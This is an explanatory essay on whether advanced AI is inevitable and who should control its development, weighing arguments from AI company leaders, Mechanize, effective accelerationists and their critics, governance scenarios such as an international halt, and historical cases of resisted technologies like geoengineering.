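# Whether advanced AI is inevitable and who should control its development

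## What is claimed to be inevitable, and what control over AI means

Advanced AI is AI that can do at least most human intellectual work. Companies in the United States and China are competing to build it, and many of the people who run or fund them believe nobody can prevent it. Some conclude that a few companies, or one government, should lead the work. Opponents answer that states can slow or stop it, and that the decision belongs to legislatures, international bodies or the public. The dispute combines a prediction about technology with a claim about who should hold power, and much of the confusion comes from assuming that the claim follows from the prediction.

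An inevitability claim is the claim that a given kind of AI will appear whatever any person, company or state decides. This is stronger than a forecast, which may put the probability high only because people seem likely to choose to build that AI. In November 2026, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, forecast superintelligence without calling it inevitable. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026), Wang wrote that superintelligence is arriving and in the same post urged the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable. He expected it on the industry's "default path" but thought the industry could leave that path.

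Many claims of inevitability rest on technological determinism, the view that physical limits and economic incentives, rather than choices, fix which technologies appear and in what order. Mechanize's argument that full automation cannot be prevented is one example. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of AI scenarios, accepts that physical and energy limits rule out some futures and that attention to technical dependencies helps identify the likely paths of development. But it objects that determinists understate how far institutions and interests shape the path, and so miss the points at which people could change it.

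### The kinds of AI in question

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI about as capable as people across nearly all intellectual tasks, but more precise definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% using the test batteries that psychologists use on people. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind require only the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's 2018 definition is highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the whole approach, arguing that human thinking is not general. A system could meet one of these definitions years before another, so anyone who calls AGI inevitable has to specify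 which one they mean.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, so a program that beats every human at one board game does not qualify. By Genewein and colleagues' standard, it would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

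Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, with less and less human work. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include cases where progress only speeds up by some multiple or where the gains soon fizzle out. The explosive case assumes hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling comes sooner than the last, rather than ordinary exponential growth, in which each doubling takes equally long. If the doublings took a year, then six months, then three months and so on, infinitely many would fit inside two years, which no physical process can achieve. Genewein and colleagues expect growth to slow well before then, because training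 runs, experiments and chip-making take time, energy and money even if machines do all the thinking. It is unknown when that slowdown would come, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that researchers disagree over whether an explosion is possible at all.

As of December 2026, AI does a good deal of work that only specialists could do a few years ago. Genewein and colleagues list examples from this year, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Anthropic, a leading AI company, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that in March 2024 its models could finish software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later they could finish tasks that take twelve hours. By May 2026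 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged, though people there were still better at choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust. Genewein and colleagues do not count current models as AGI because the models' abilities, though superhuman in places, are still too uneven.

### The argument step by step

The argument that runs from inevitability to control by a few has six steps.

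1. Advanced AI is possible.
2. Somebody will want to build it.
3. No agreement can stop everybody.
4. So holding back changes only who builds it.
5. So the more responsible should build it.
6. So control should rest with a few.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was "probably inevitable" from the invention of the transistor. He argues that if one company declines to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If all the companies in democratic countries stopped, he writes, authoritarian countries would keep going, and no enforcement mechanism exists that might persuade them to stop. The claim of inevitability depends on which AI is meant, since Anthropic itself calls recursive self-improvement "not inevitable". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2019, "Technology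 happens because it is possible." The newsletter Obsolete, which quotes the remark, reports that people inside the laboratories also reason that somebody else would otherwise build the technology less responsibly.

A reader can reject the argument at any of these steps. Many things that could be built never are, so the demand for advanced AI needs its own evidence, and there is a lot of it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade, and Amodei puts the money to be made at trillions of dollars a year. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, replies that modern societies often forgo valuable technology out of caution, as with nuclear power, and that people would not collect the gains from an economy of vastly superhuman machines. That may be true, but it is a reason not to want superintelligence, and those with the money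 plainly do want it.

It is much less certain whether an agreement could hold. Borretti counts two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, spending hundreds of billions of dollars to push it slightly forward, and asks how anything so centralized can be inevitable. The count is too low, since Google DeepMind is at least a third, but the point still holds with a few more companies. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in the essay Keep the Future Human, calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate" and thinks limits would take less international cooperation than people might suppose. Amodei's objection about enforcement is the serious one, and it concerns verification, the means by which one party to an agreement checks that another keeps it. Today's largest training runs need many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. But costs are falling. Genewein and colleagues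 treat a fourfold yearly reduction as conservative, and at that rate computing work that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years. Inspectors who watched only the largest sites would miss more of the important work each year, unless the agreement also slowed the research and chip-making that reduce costs.

Even if no agreement could bind everybody, restraint might still change when advanced AI arrives and how carefully its builders work. Amodei, for example, wants democracies to deny chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies for a few years, and to "spend" the lead on building more carefully. Someone can therefore think that stopping AI development is untenable and still believe that policy affects its timing.

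Careful developers who take part in building advanced AI may bring its arrival forward. If the date were fixed, the case for taking part would be strong, because abstaining would not delay it and would leave the work to people who care less about safety. But Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that belief in AGI's inevitability creates pressure to get there first, and that if AGI does become inevitable, the main reason will be that enough powerful competitors believed it was. Each competitor can also regard itself as the responsible one. Being responsible helps only if the builder can control what it builds, which nobody has yet shown to be possible for superintelligence.

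The claim that the responsible should build advanced AI supports control by a few only with a further premise, for instance that wider oversight would be too slow or would leak dangerous knowledge. Amodei does not draw that conclusion. His essay calls for a common legal framework over the competing companies and for development accountable to the public interest, and says that those at the forefront "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power."

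In political debate, people tend not to separate these steps. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. A vice president of the chipmaker Nvidia told the senators that the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought that superhuman AI might be a couple of years away and knew that experts had called for a pause, but did not expect one to happen. Leach also notes that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable, yet so delicate that regulation might stunt it. These claims are consistent if AI will be developed somewhere in the world regardless, but regulation could endanger the American lead in it. In that case, the argument against regulation is about who leads and does not depend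 on AI being inevitable.

People who claim that advanced AI is inevitable often benefit from the claim, too. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* points out that once AI looks unstoppable, questions about its cost and who answers for it sound like resistance to progress. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays by company leaders, found that the essays present AGI as the next age of history and obscure the recent investment decisions behind it. This doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence beyond the word of the people selling AI.

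### "Eventually" and "soon"

Borretti's best point is that "inevitable" sets no time limit. Almost anything may happen eventually, so a speaker can go from saying that AI will arrive "in a million years" to concluding "so we should build it today." Borretti proposes writing "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years.

The number of years considered, n, matters a lot. If superintelligence has the same chance p of arriving in each year, given that it has not already arrived, the chance that it arrives within n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose that p is initially 20% and that some policy halves it to 10%.

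| Chance of arrival per year | Within 5 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 96% |
| none for 10 years, then 20% | 0% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 5% | 26% |

Halving the yearly chance barely changes the 30-year figure but lowers the 5-year one by 26 percentage points. The date by which arrival is as likely as not moves from a little over three years away to about six and a half. A ten-year halt that then fails completely leaves the 30-year figure near 99%, but it delays arrival by ten years. So a person can believe both that superintelligence is all but certain within a generation and that a great deal depends on policy. The claim that it will arrive "eventually" is also open to doubt, because a prohibition that kept the yearly chance at 1% (the bottom row) would make arrival within 30 years unlikely.

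The numbers are invented, and the constant rate is a simplification. Recursive self-improvement would make the yearly chance rise over time. If only training were halted, the chance might jump when the halt ended, because chips and methods would have kept improving.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning hardware adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for cheaper computing, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient methods, then round the product down from about 11. The investment factor depends on a decision that investors renew every year, although people often cite such curves as if they were laws of nature. If spending stayed level for five years, all else equal, effective compute would end up at about 1/98 of its trend level (2.5 multiplied by itself five times is about 98). The gap would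 probably be wider, because better algorithms also come partly from spending on experiments.

### Five powers over development

Control over development means the powers to decide whether anyone builds advanced AI, how fast, by whom, who gains from it, and who can stop it. It is distinct from technical control of a running system. Different people or institutions can hold these powers. At present, frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that train the most capable models, largely set the speed, using investors' money. Governments can influence some of these decisions without influencing others. Export controls on chips affect who builds advanced AI and how fast a rival can follow, but not who gains from it. A compute threshold gives a regulator some say over whether a system is built at all, by applying rules or a prohibition to models trained with more than a set number of calculations.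 A developer that publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run and change, spreads the gains and the ability to build further. It also gives up the power to stop the model's use or further development, because nobody can recall the copies.

Slowing AI development also gives some people power over it. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and someone has to judge what counts as keeping up. Anthropic's policy of building AI while slowing its pace leaves much of that judgment to a company. A moratorium, which halts a defined kind of development until stated conditions are met, needs inspectors with access to data centers and a body with the authority to decide when the conditions are met. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) observes that people who warn of extinction tend to push for centralized control,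 while accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, reject regulation. Without regulation, whoever has the most chips keeps these powers.

### The main positions

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher sort the possible responses into four scenarios. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that believes building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction.

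In Off Switch and Halt, states work together to build the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere, and later use them for a moratorium that could last decades. Governments would jointly decide whether development continues and how fast. A proposed international agreement to halt superintelligence takes this approach.

In the US National Project, the American government plays a leading role in AI development, races to build superintelligence before China, and uses its advantage to control AI worldwide. One state would then hold nearly all of the five powers.

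Light-Touch is close to the present arrangement. Company heads and boards direct the work and governments intervene little. Barnett and Scher doubt that it can last, because they expect governments to step in once AI becomes important enough to war and national security.

In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, no treaty exists, but each great power can see what its rivals are building and threatens to wreck any project that looks dangerous. Each power can therefore stop the others, and fear of sabotage determines how fast AI develops.

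Barnett and Scher favor the halt and call the other three reckless. They rate the national project high on loss of control, war and locking in a bad political order. They rate Light-Touch high on loss of control and misuse, and Threat of Sabotage high only on war. They rate the halt low on everything except bad lock-in, which they rate medium. They concede that governments could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends, and this concession carries more weight because they favor the halt. The ratings are the judgments of two committed advocates and have no probabilities attached.

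All four scenarios assume that advanced AI would transform society, which some people doubt. Fisher and Severini call those who expect a transformation transformationalists and those who do not skeptics, and divide each camp into strong and weak. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think the transformation is certain, while weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it is probable. Only the strong group claims that it is inevitable. Weak skeptics accept long-range prediction but expect less change. The physicist Theodore Modis, for example, holds that growth under competition always levels off in an S-shaped curve. Strong skeptics, among them the economist Daron Acemoglu, distrust long-range predictions altogether.

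Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions that technical knowledge cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist without biology and people would recognize it, how long a stretch of history can support a prediction, and whether new ideas will come faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up. On the third question, skeptics can cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. But skeptics' own forecast curves have also failed. Modis once expected internet use to level off at around 72%, and in the United States it has passed 90%.

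Recent results leave skeptics fewer grounds for doubt. Acemoglu argued in 2024 that systems which learn from humans would not outperform them at work whose desired outcome is hard to define. Such systems already outperform humans where the goal is clear. In a test that Anthropic runs on each new model, the model tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. By April 2026 Claude averaged a speedup of about 52-fold, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. That result is little evidence about work without a clear goal, or about wages, output and the fate of states, so skepticism about those is still tenable. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an essay against a treaty ban, compares AI to railroads, aviation and radio, and recommends what worked for them: clear government standards and cheap procedures for meeting them. On that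 view, no emergency justifies handing development to a few companies or to a world inspectorate, and the dispute over control should be about who approves a system for use, who checks its outputs and who answers for the damage when it fails.

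## Mechanize's argument that full automation cannot be prevented

Mechanize is a startup whose stated aim is to automate the entire economy. In October 2025 its founders explained why they think nobody can stop that from happening. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, start from a choice that seemed to face their own company. It could build agents, meaning AI systems that do whole jobs without human help, or it could build tools that help people do their jobs. They decided that the choice was an illusion, because agents that fully replace workers will be so much more useful than tools that somebody is bound to build them. All that remains to decide, in their view, is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it. (Matthew Barnett of Mechanize is a different person from Peter Barnett, who favors an international halt.)

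Mechanize calls the automation of virtually all human jobs inevitable but gives no date. It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can hold the water back for a time with barriers, but it still reaches the valley floor. Mechanize accepts that bans can delay a technology, and much of the moral argument depends on this concession.

The most detailed reply is *Technocalvinism* (2025) by Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI models meant to serve individual users. Drago answers the Mechanize essay claim by claim and names its view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before anyone is born who will be saved and who will be damned.

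### Are technologies discovered or chosen?

Barnett and colleagues argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses. This goes much further than the claim that inventions depend on earlier inventions, which few people would dispute. Nobody could make a telescope, for example, before somebody had learned to grind lenses.

Their evidence includes simultaneous inventions. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process still used to smelt the world's aluminum. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain, working separately, ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day, February 14, 1876. Barnett and colleagues fit OpenAI's language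 model GPT-4 into the same pattern. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

They also point to the Aztecs and the Spanish, who by 1519 had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, street grids around central plazas, currency, a concept of zero, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in biology, where vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) separately evolved camera-like eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina.

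Famous cases of simultaneous invention show that it happens, but little about how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that measured its frequency. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of around 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit results before publishing them, about 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of US patents. If the chance that somebody else publishes a given idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. For a typical paper or patent, then, probably nobody else was about to make the same discovery.

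Important ideas are less likely to go undiscovered because more people pursue them. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the chance of discovery is 10% a year, the chance that nobody makes the discovery within 20 years drops to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of human knowledge is robust while the positions of the branches and twigs are not. This supports Mechanize's argument where it most needs support, since a machine able to replace paid workers would obviously be valuable. But it counts against the broader claim about order and form. The ideas most likely to wait for decades are those whose importance nobody sees beforehand, and an early step toward a technology can be one of these even when the technology itself is obviously valuable.

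The GPT-4 example has a related weakness. The two-year gap is short, but it starts when the chips became available, and OpenAI needed more than computing power. Drago notes that Google chose to publish the research behind the transformer, the design on which such models rest, though secrecy might have been more profitable, and that OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. Drago thinks decisions like these brought general AI decades closer. The estimate of decades is a guess, but the decisions were real, and the two-year gap doesn't account for them.

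Modern science offers a cleaner test of convergence than the Aztecs do. The First World War cut scientists off from enemy journals, and the two sides' papers grew further apart in subject every year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up fields that Americans had barely entered. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years and found nobody in the United States who could help, though Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems. These communities shared a starting point but still diverged, at least in the details.

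Drago's main counterexample is the wheel. The peoples of Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but built no carts or wagons, although the Maya laid a road more than sixty miles long. Some historians blame a lack of draft animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows and handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas, which carried loads on their backs but pulled nothing. Mesoamericans invented the wheel independently, which supports determinism. But their failure to use it for transport is evidence against determinism, and this matters for AI because replacing workers depends as much on using the technology as on inventing it.

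One could answer that Mexico has wheels now. Drago calls that answer unfalsifiable because a believer can say of any missing technology that it has not arrived yet, and this is a real danger. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that several people normally make a scientific discovery independently. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton thought that when only one person made a discovery, others would have made it too if they had not been forestalled. On that reading, any discovery supports the theory, whether one person made it or several did.

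In *No True Scotland*, Maas criticizes a similar habit of dismissing awkward premodern cases because those societies were not truly technological. The best defense of the habit is that market competition since the industrial revolution has pushed technology along a more predictable path. Maas replies that earlier societies innovated too, and that historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, so nobody can say which older cases are irrelevant. Even so, there is a good reason to expect more convergence today. A company or state that turns down a useful technology now usually has a rival that will adopt it, while the Aztecs had no neighbor with carts.

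In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy takes a position between the two camps. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that evolution would take a radically different course if it restarted from some earlier point, which makes the camera eye look less typical than Mechanize suggests. Clancy thinks this goes too far for technology, partly because inventors, unlike evolution, can survey what is possible. In Clancy's view, accident and policy can greatly change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but the major paradigms would probably appear eventually.

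Some critics reject even that much convergence, because small causes can have enormous effects. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack, which may have prevented a nuclear war. The critics argue that if history depends on such moments, its possible paths should diverge. *Human agency at stake*, a response to this argument, objects that the argument leans toward crediting history to the will of individuals. Petrov's decision also had little to do with which technologies the survivors would go on to build. Unpredictable events can still fit a predictable long-term pattern, as weather does within the seasons.

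### Can anyone steer?

Barnett and colleagues address two objections, that the world has stopped human cloning and that the United States nearly gave up nuclear power. They answer that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and dams generate electricity at about the same cost. They argue that the real test is a technology without substitutes, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to limit them. Cloning, they say, would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, and it became feasible only about a generation ago. They conclude more narrowly that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages.

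Mechanize also cites three failed attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchies censored printing but could not hold back Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and its controls collapsed within five years. But all of these technologies already existed, and people could copy them cheaply. The failures show how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody can prevent one that hasn't been built yet and needs huge sites full of scarce chips. Even nuclear weapons, which already exist, have not spread to most states.

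Drago points out that the essay first claims technologies appear almost spontaneously once the prerequisites are in place, but later claims this only of technologies with a decisive advantage. This is a fair criticism of the opening, though the narrower claim may still be true. Drago's counterexample is renewable energy, which could not compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors had covered years of losses. Barnett and colleagues could reply that their argument allows for choice here because energy sources are substitutes for one another. But they overlook that policy helped create the substitute. A technology that looks irreplaceable may have a rival twenty years later if somebody pays to develop one.

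Drago also argues that the rule about decisive advantages can't be tested. If people call a technology decisive only after somebody has built it, and unimportant if nobody has, no example could ever disprove the rule. This objection works against careless versions of the rule, but not when the advantage is plain in advance. The advantage of full automation is plain because pay is the largest cost in most rich economies, and employers would save a great deal of it. To refute the narrowed claim, a critic would need an example of a technology that promised a fast, overwhelming advantage but that states gave up for a long time.

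The historical record also comes from a humanity that coordinates badly, and its coordination could improve. A civilization that was good at making and keeping agreements could deliberately choose which technologies to develop. Institutions might need a century to improve that much, while advanced AI might arrive in a decade or two. But an agreement on AI would only have to cover one industry, and a delay of even a few years would be more valuable if people used it to develop ways to verify compliance.

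### From better machines to the end of human work

Barnett and colleagues argue for full automation by comparing a better vacuum for a cleaner with a robot that needs no cleaner. With the vacuum, every room still takes up somebody's time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once. The reasoning is sound, and it gets stronger as tools improve. If a person still has to do 5% of the work on a job, in sequence with the machine, no tool can speed that job up more than 20-fold, a limit that doesn't apply to a system that needs no person.

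This explains why somebody would want to build such agents, but it does not establish that they would take over virtually every job, because laws can reserve work for people and customers can prefer human workers. Barnett and colleagues reply that any nation that chose not to adopt AI would quickly fall far behind. That is a strong argument against refusing AI altogether, but a weaker one against automating most industry while keeping human judges, teachers and nurses.

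Drago proposes a competing line of development, in which AI makes people productive enough to stay in the economy. Workers whose jobs are at risk would pay for such tools. Because individual buyers outnumber companies, toolmakers would get feedback faster and could improve their products quickly, much as solar panels became cheaper with scale. Drago would also fund personal models that act for one user, cheap models that people run on their own hardware, and superhuman systems for single fields, like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Drago concedes that nobody can guarantee success, and that the market for such tools could collapse if too many people lost their incomes first.

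Part of Drago's case is out of date because it relied on the clumsiness of agents in 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then. The case also relies on the scarcity of talent. Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was refused, and reportedly had to add another half billion. Researchers who can command such sums have real influence over what companies build, though that influence shrinks as AI takes over more of the research. Drago has shown that an alternative is worth trying, but has not answered the point about the ceiling on any work that still needs a person, except for jobs in which the person adds something that customers want.

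In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller criticizes Mechanize from a position much closer to its own. Keller believes that how a society produces things largely predicts what kind of society it is. Rice, for example, needs shared irrigation, while wheat suits family farms. But Keller argues that not every society has to develop the same way, just as some water sits in mountain lakes instead of reaching the sea and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The Amish still live as they choose within a modern economy.

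Keller's better argument is that an inevitable change can happen in different ways. Britain was always going to lose its empire, because it was too small to pay for one indefinitely. The United States broke away quickly, Canada and Australia drifted into independence, and in India the change displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. All four became independent, but the differences in how they did so still matter. Similarly, even if full automation is certain, people may be able to influence who owns the machines and whether elected governments are ready for them.

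### Would full automation be good?

Barnett and colleagues discuss this question only briefly. They expect material abundance, medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain, so they conclude that people should speed up the change. They do not estimate the downsides.

Drago recalls that one of them, Matthew Barnett, had estimated earlier in 2025 that the chance of human wages falling below subsistence was about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He reasoned that AI workers may multiply faster than the land, energy and equipment that all workers need, so that each additional worker adds less output. A wage that covers a machine's running costs might then be too low to feed a person.

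Low wages need not mean poverty if people have other income. Mechanize has argued elsewhere that people would have such income, because rich countries already redistribute on a vast scale against the wishes of the wealthy. But those countries depend on their citizens to work and pay taxes. Keller and Drago both point to states that live off oil or minerals, whose rulers need the population less and often treat it worse. Mechanize's determinism supports this objection, because if economic incentives determine what happens, a government that no longer needs its people's labor has less reason to look after them. Mechanize cites Qatar, which shows that a resource-rich state can share its wealth, but Drago replies that most such states have done worse.

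The essay also gives no one any of the powers over development. In its account, demand determines whether and how fast firms build the agents, and nobody can stop them. In practice, this leaves the decisions to whoever has the capital, while everyone else depends on taxes that a legislature must still be strong enough to collect.

### Does "someone else would do it" excuse the doer?

According to the replaceability argument, the effect of an action is the difference between what happens if you act and what happens if you don't. If an equally able engineer would take a job the day after you turned it down, your refusal would change almost nothing. Applied to Mechanize, the argument implies that the company does little harm by building something others would build anyway.

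A developer is replaceable only if the technology would arrive at about the same time and in about the same form without them, and inevitability implies only that it arrives eventually. At the 10% yearly rate that Clancy uses for important discoveries, the average wait for the next discoverer is ten years, though it may be weeks or months when several rich companies are pursuing the same goal. Individual researchers also vary in how replaceable they are, since companies would hardly bid over a billion dollars for one they could easily replace.

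A short delay to full automation can save many lives. Suppose a company brings full automation forward by one week. About 60 million people die each year, and if automation would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a week's delay would mean about 115,000 more deaths. Now suppose an additional year of preparation would cut the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, one week's share of that reduction would save about 1.5 million lives on average. The two effects balance if a year of preparation cuts the risk by 0.075 percentage points. Apart from the population and the number of deaths, these figures are invented, and they leave out future generations. But they show that "only a week" is a poor excuse, because a week can affect many lives whether delay saves or loses lives overall.

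Keller recognizes that slowing down harms people, such as those whom self-driving cars would have saved, and that speeding up leaves society less time to prepare. Keller objects to builders who present themselves as "innocent agents of gravity" instead of arguing that the benefits are worth the risk.

Someone who builds more carefully than their likely replacement has a better defense, and Amodei's argument about responsible developers relies on it. Mechanize cannot easily use this defense, because its founders do not claim to be more careful than others. They invite engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago sees a contradiction in recruiting people to an inevitable cause, and compares it to Marx writing a pamphlet to start a revolution that he thought history guaranteed. A person can be sure that something will come and still want it sooner, or want a share of the profits, so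 this isn't quite a contradiction. But by asking engineers to accelerate automation, the founders in effect admit that people's choices can affect when it arrives.

A builder might be responsible for harm even if the same harm would have happened without them. If two companies each release something harmful, and each can truthfully say that the other would have done it anyway, accepting that excuse means holding neither responsible. Drago compares using incentives as an excuse to a soldier saying he was following orders. People who judge actions purely by their consequences will reject that comparison, but they still need to show that the benefits outweigh the harms, which they can't do just by arguing that the technology is inevitable.

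### Who gains from the claim

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that talk of AGI gives the industry's plans a "veneer of inevitability". It says investors keep paying for data centers because AGI always seems close, and governments have an excuse not to address the harm current systems do. The promise of AGI can also be used to justify almost any harm, as when former Google chief Eric Schmidt defended AI's energy use by saying AI was more likely than people to solve climate change. Nurses and parents lose their say over AI in hospitals and schools to people with technical expertise. The institute says those who warn of extinction add to the effect because they too portray the technology as all-powerful.

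None of this shows that the claim is false. A company that sells automation would probably call it inevitable whether or not it was, so its claim is barely evidence either way. The same applies to Drago, whose company sells the alternative. AI Now's evidence that AGI is far off dates from early 2025 and includes a survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would achieve it. Later results, such as the proof about the equations of fluid flow, have greatly weakened that evidence. AI Now's argument is stronger where it builds on Fisher and Severini's point that belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling because it pushes competitors to race. AI Now adds that the belief also attracts money and discourages regulation.

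### Effective accelerationism

A second source of the claim is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), written by two pseudonymous founders of the movement, derives the claim from physics. It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, the tendency of some matter to arrange itself so that it absorbs useful energy and gives it off as heat. Jezos and bayeslord infer that the universe favors life, then intelligence, then markets, because each captures more energy than the last. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilizations, which need not be human.

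England's mathematics appears to be correct. It builds on a result that G. E. Crooks published in 1999, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backward:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^ΔS

Here ΔS is the entropy, in suitable units, that the process passes to its surroundings as heat. A billiard shot on a table with friction gives off heat, so the balls have practically no chance of spontaneously retracing their paths. England extended the result to compare two possible end states. Other things being equal, the system is more likely to end in the state it reaches by giving off more energy.

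*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* explains that other things are seldom equal. England's equation also includes how far each state is from thermal equilibrium, how easily the process could reverse and how much the dissipation varies from one path to another. Nobody can calculate these for anything as complicated as a planet. Sunlight turns into heat whether it falls on bare soil or on a tree. Mercury absorbs roughly as much solar energy in total as the Earth, but it is lifeless. The theory applies to systems that receive energy from outside, as the Earth does from the sun, and the universe as a whole is not known to receive any. So the physics allows complex life under the right conditions but does not predict that civilization must keep growing, let alone that it must build advanced AI.

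Even if a tendency were natural, that would not be a reason to assist it. Infant death was natural too, and people worked hard to reduce it. If humanity can resist the supposed will of the universe, that will is not a law like gravity.

Jezos and bayeslord also argue, without relying on thermodynamics, that central planners understand complex societies badly and that a society that allows many experiments adapts better than one that a few officials control. This is a reasonable case for leaving most technologies to markets and against handing AI to a single state project. But it assumes that a failed experiment hurts mainly the people who tried it and leaves others free to learn from the result. That assumption would not hold for a superintelligence that its builders could not control.

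## Technologies that were delayed or given up

If people sometimes give up a valuable technology on purpose, then physics and incentives alone do not determine which technologies appear. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project counts only cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held off because it would harm others. A firm that drops a product because it might start a fire in its own factory doesn't count.

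The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones. Jeffrey Heninger wrote up three of them in 2023. Cases chosen this way can show that restraint happens but not how often, because nobody counted the technologies that went ahead despite similar worries.

### Geoengineering, nuclear power and deliberate infection

No country has tried the form of geoengineering in which aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) estimates its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and its worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

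Until 2006, climate scientists treated solar geoengineering as taboo and published one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, an eminent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Researchers attempted two outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023, but neither took place, because most climate scientists opposed the work, public funders rarely paid for it and environmental groups campaigned against each proposal. Governments will not use a method that nobody has tested outdoors. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) points out that the opposition is circular, since opponents object that nobody has shown the method to be safe while stopping the experiments that could show whether it is.

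The temptation is smaller than it seems from the figures in the trillions of dollars. Heninger estimates that a single large country would gain about $10 billion a year. A country also loses little by waiting, because the particles would work within months or years and the worst warming is still to come. So far, then, people have really given up only research.

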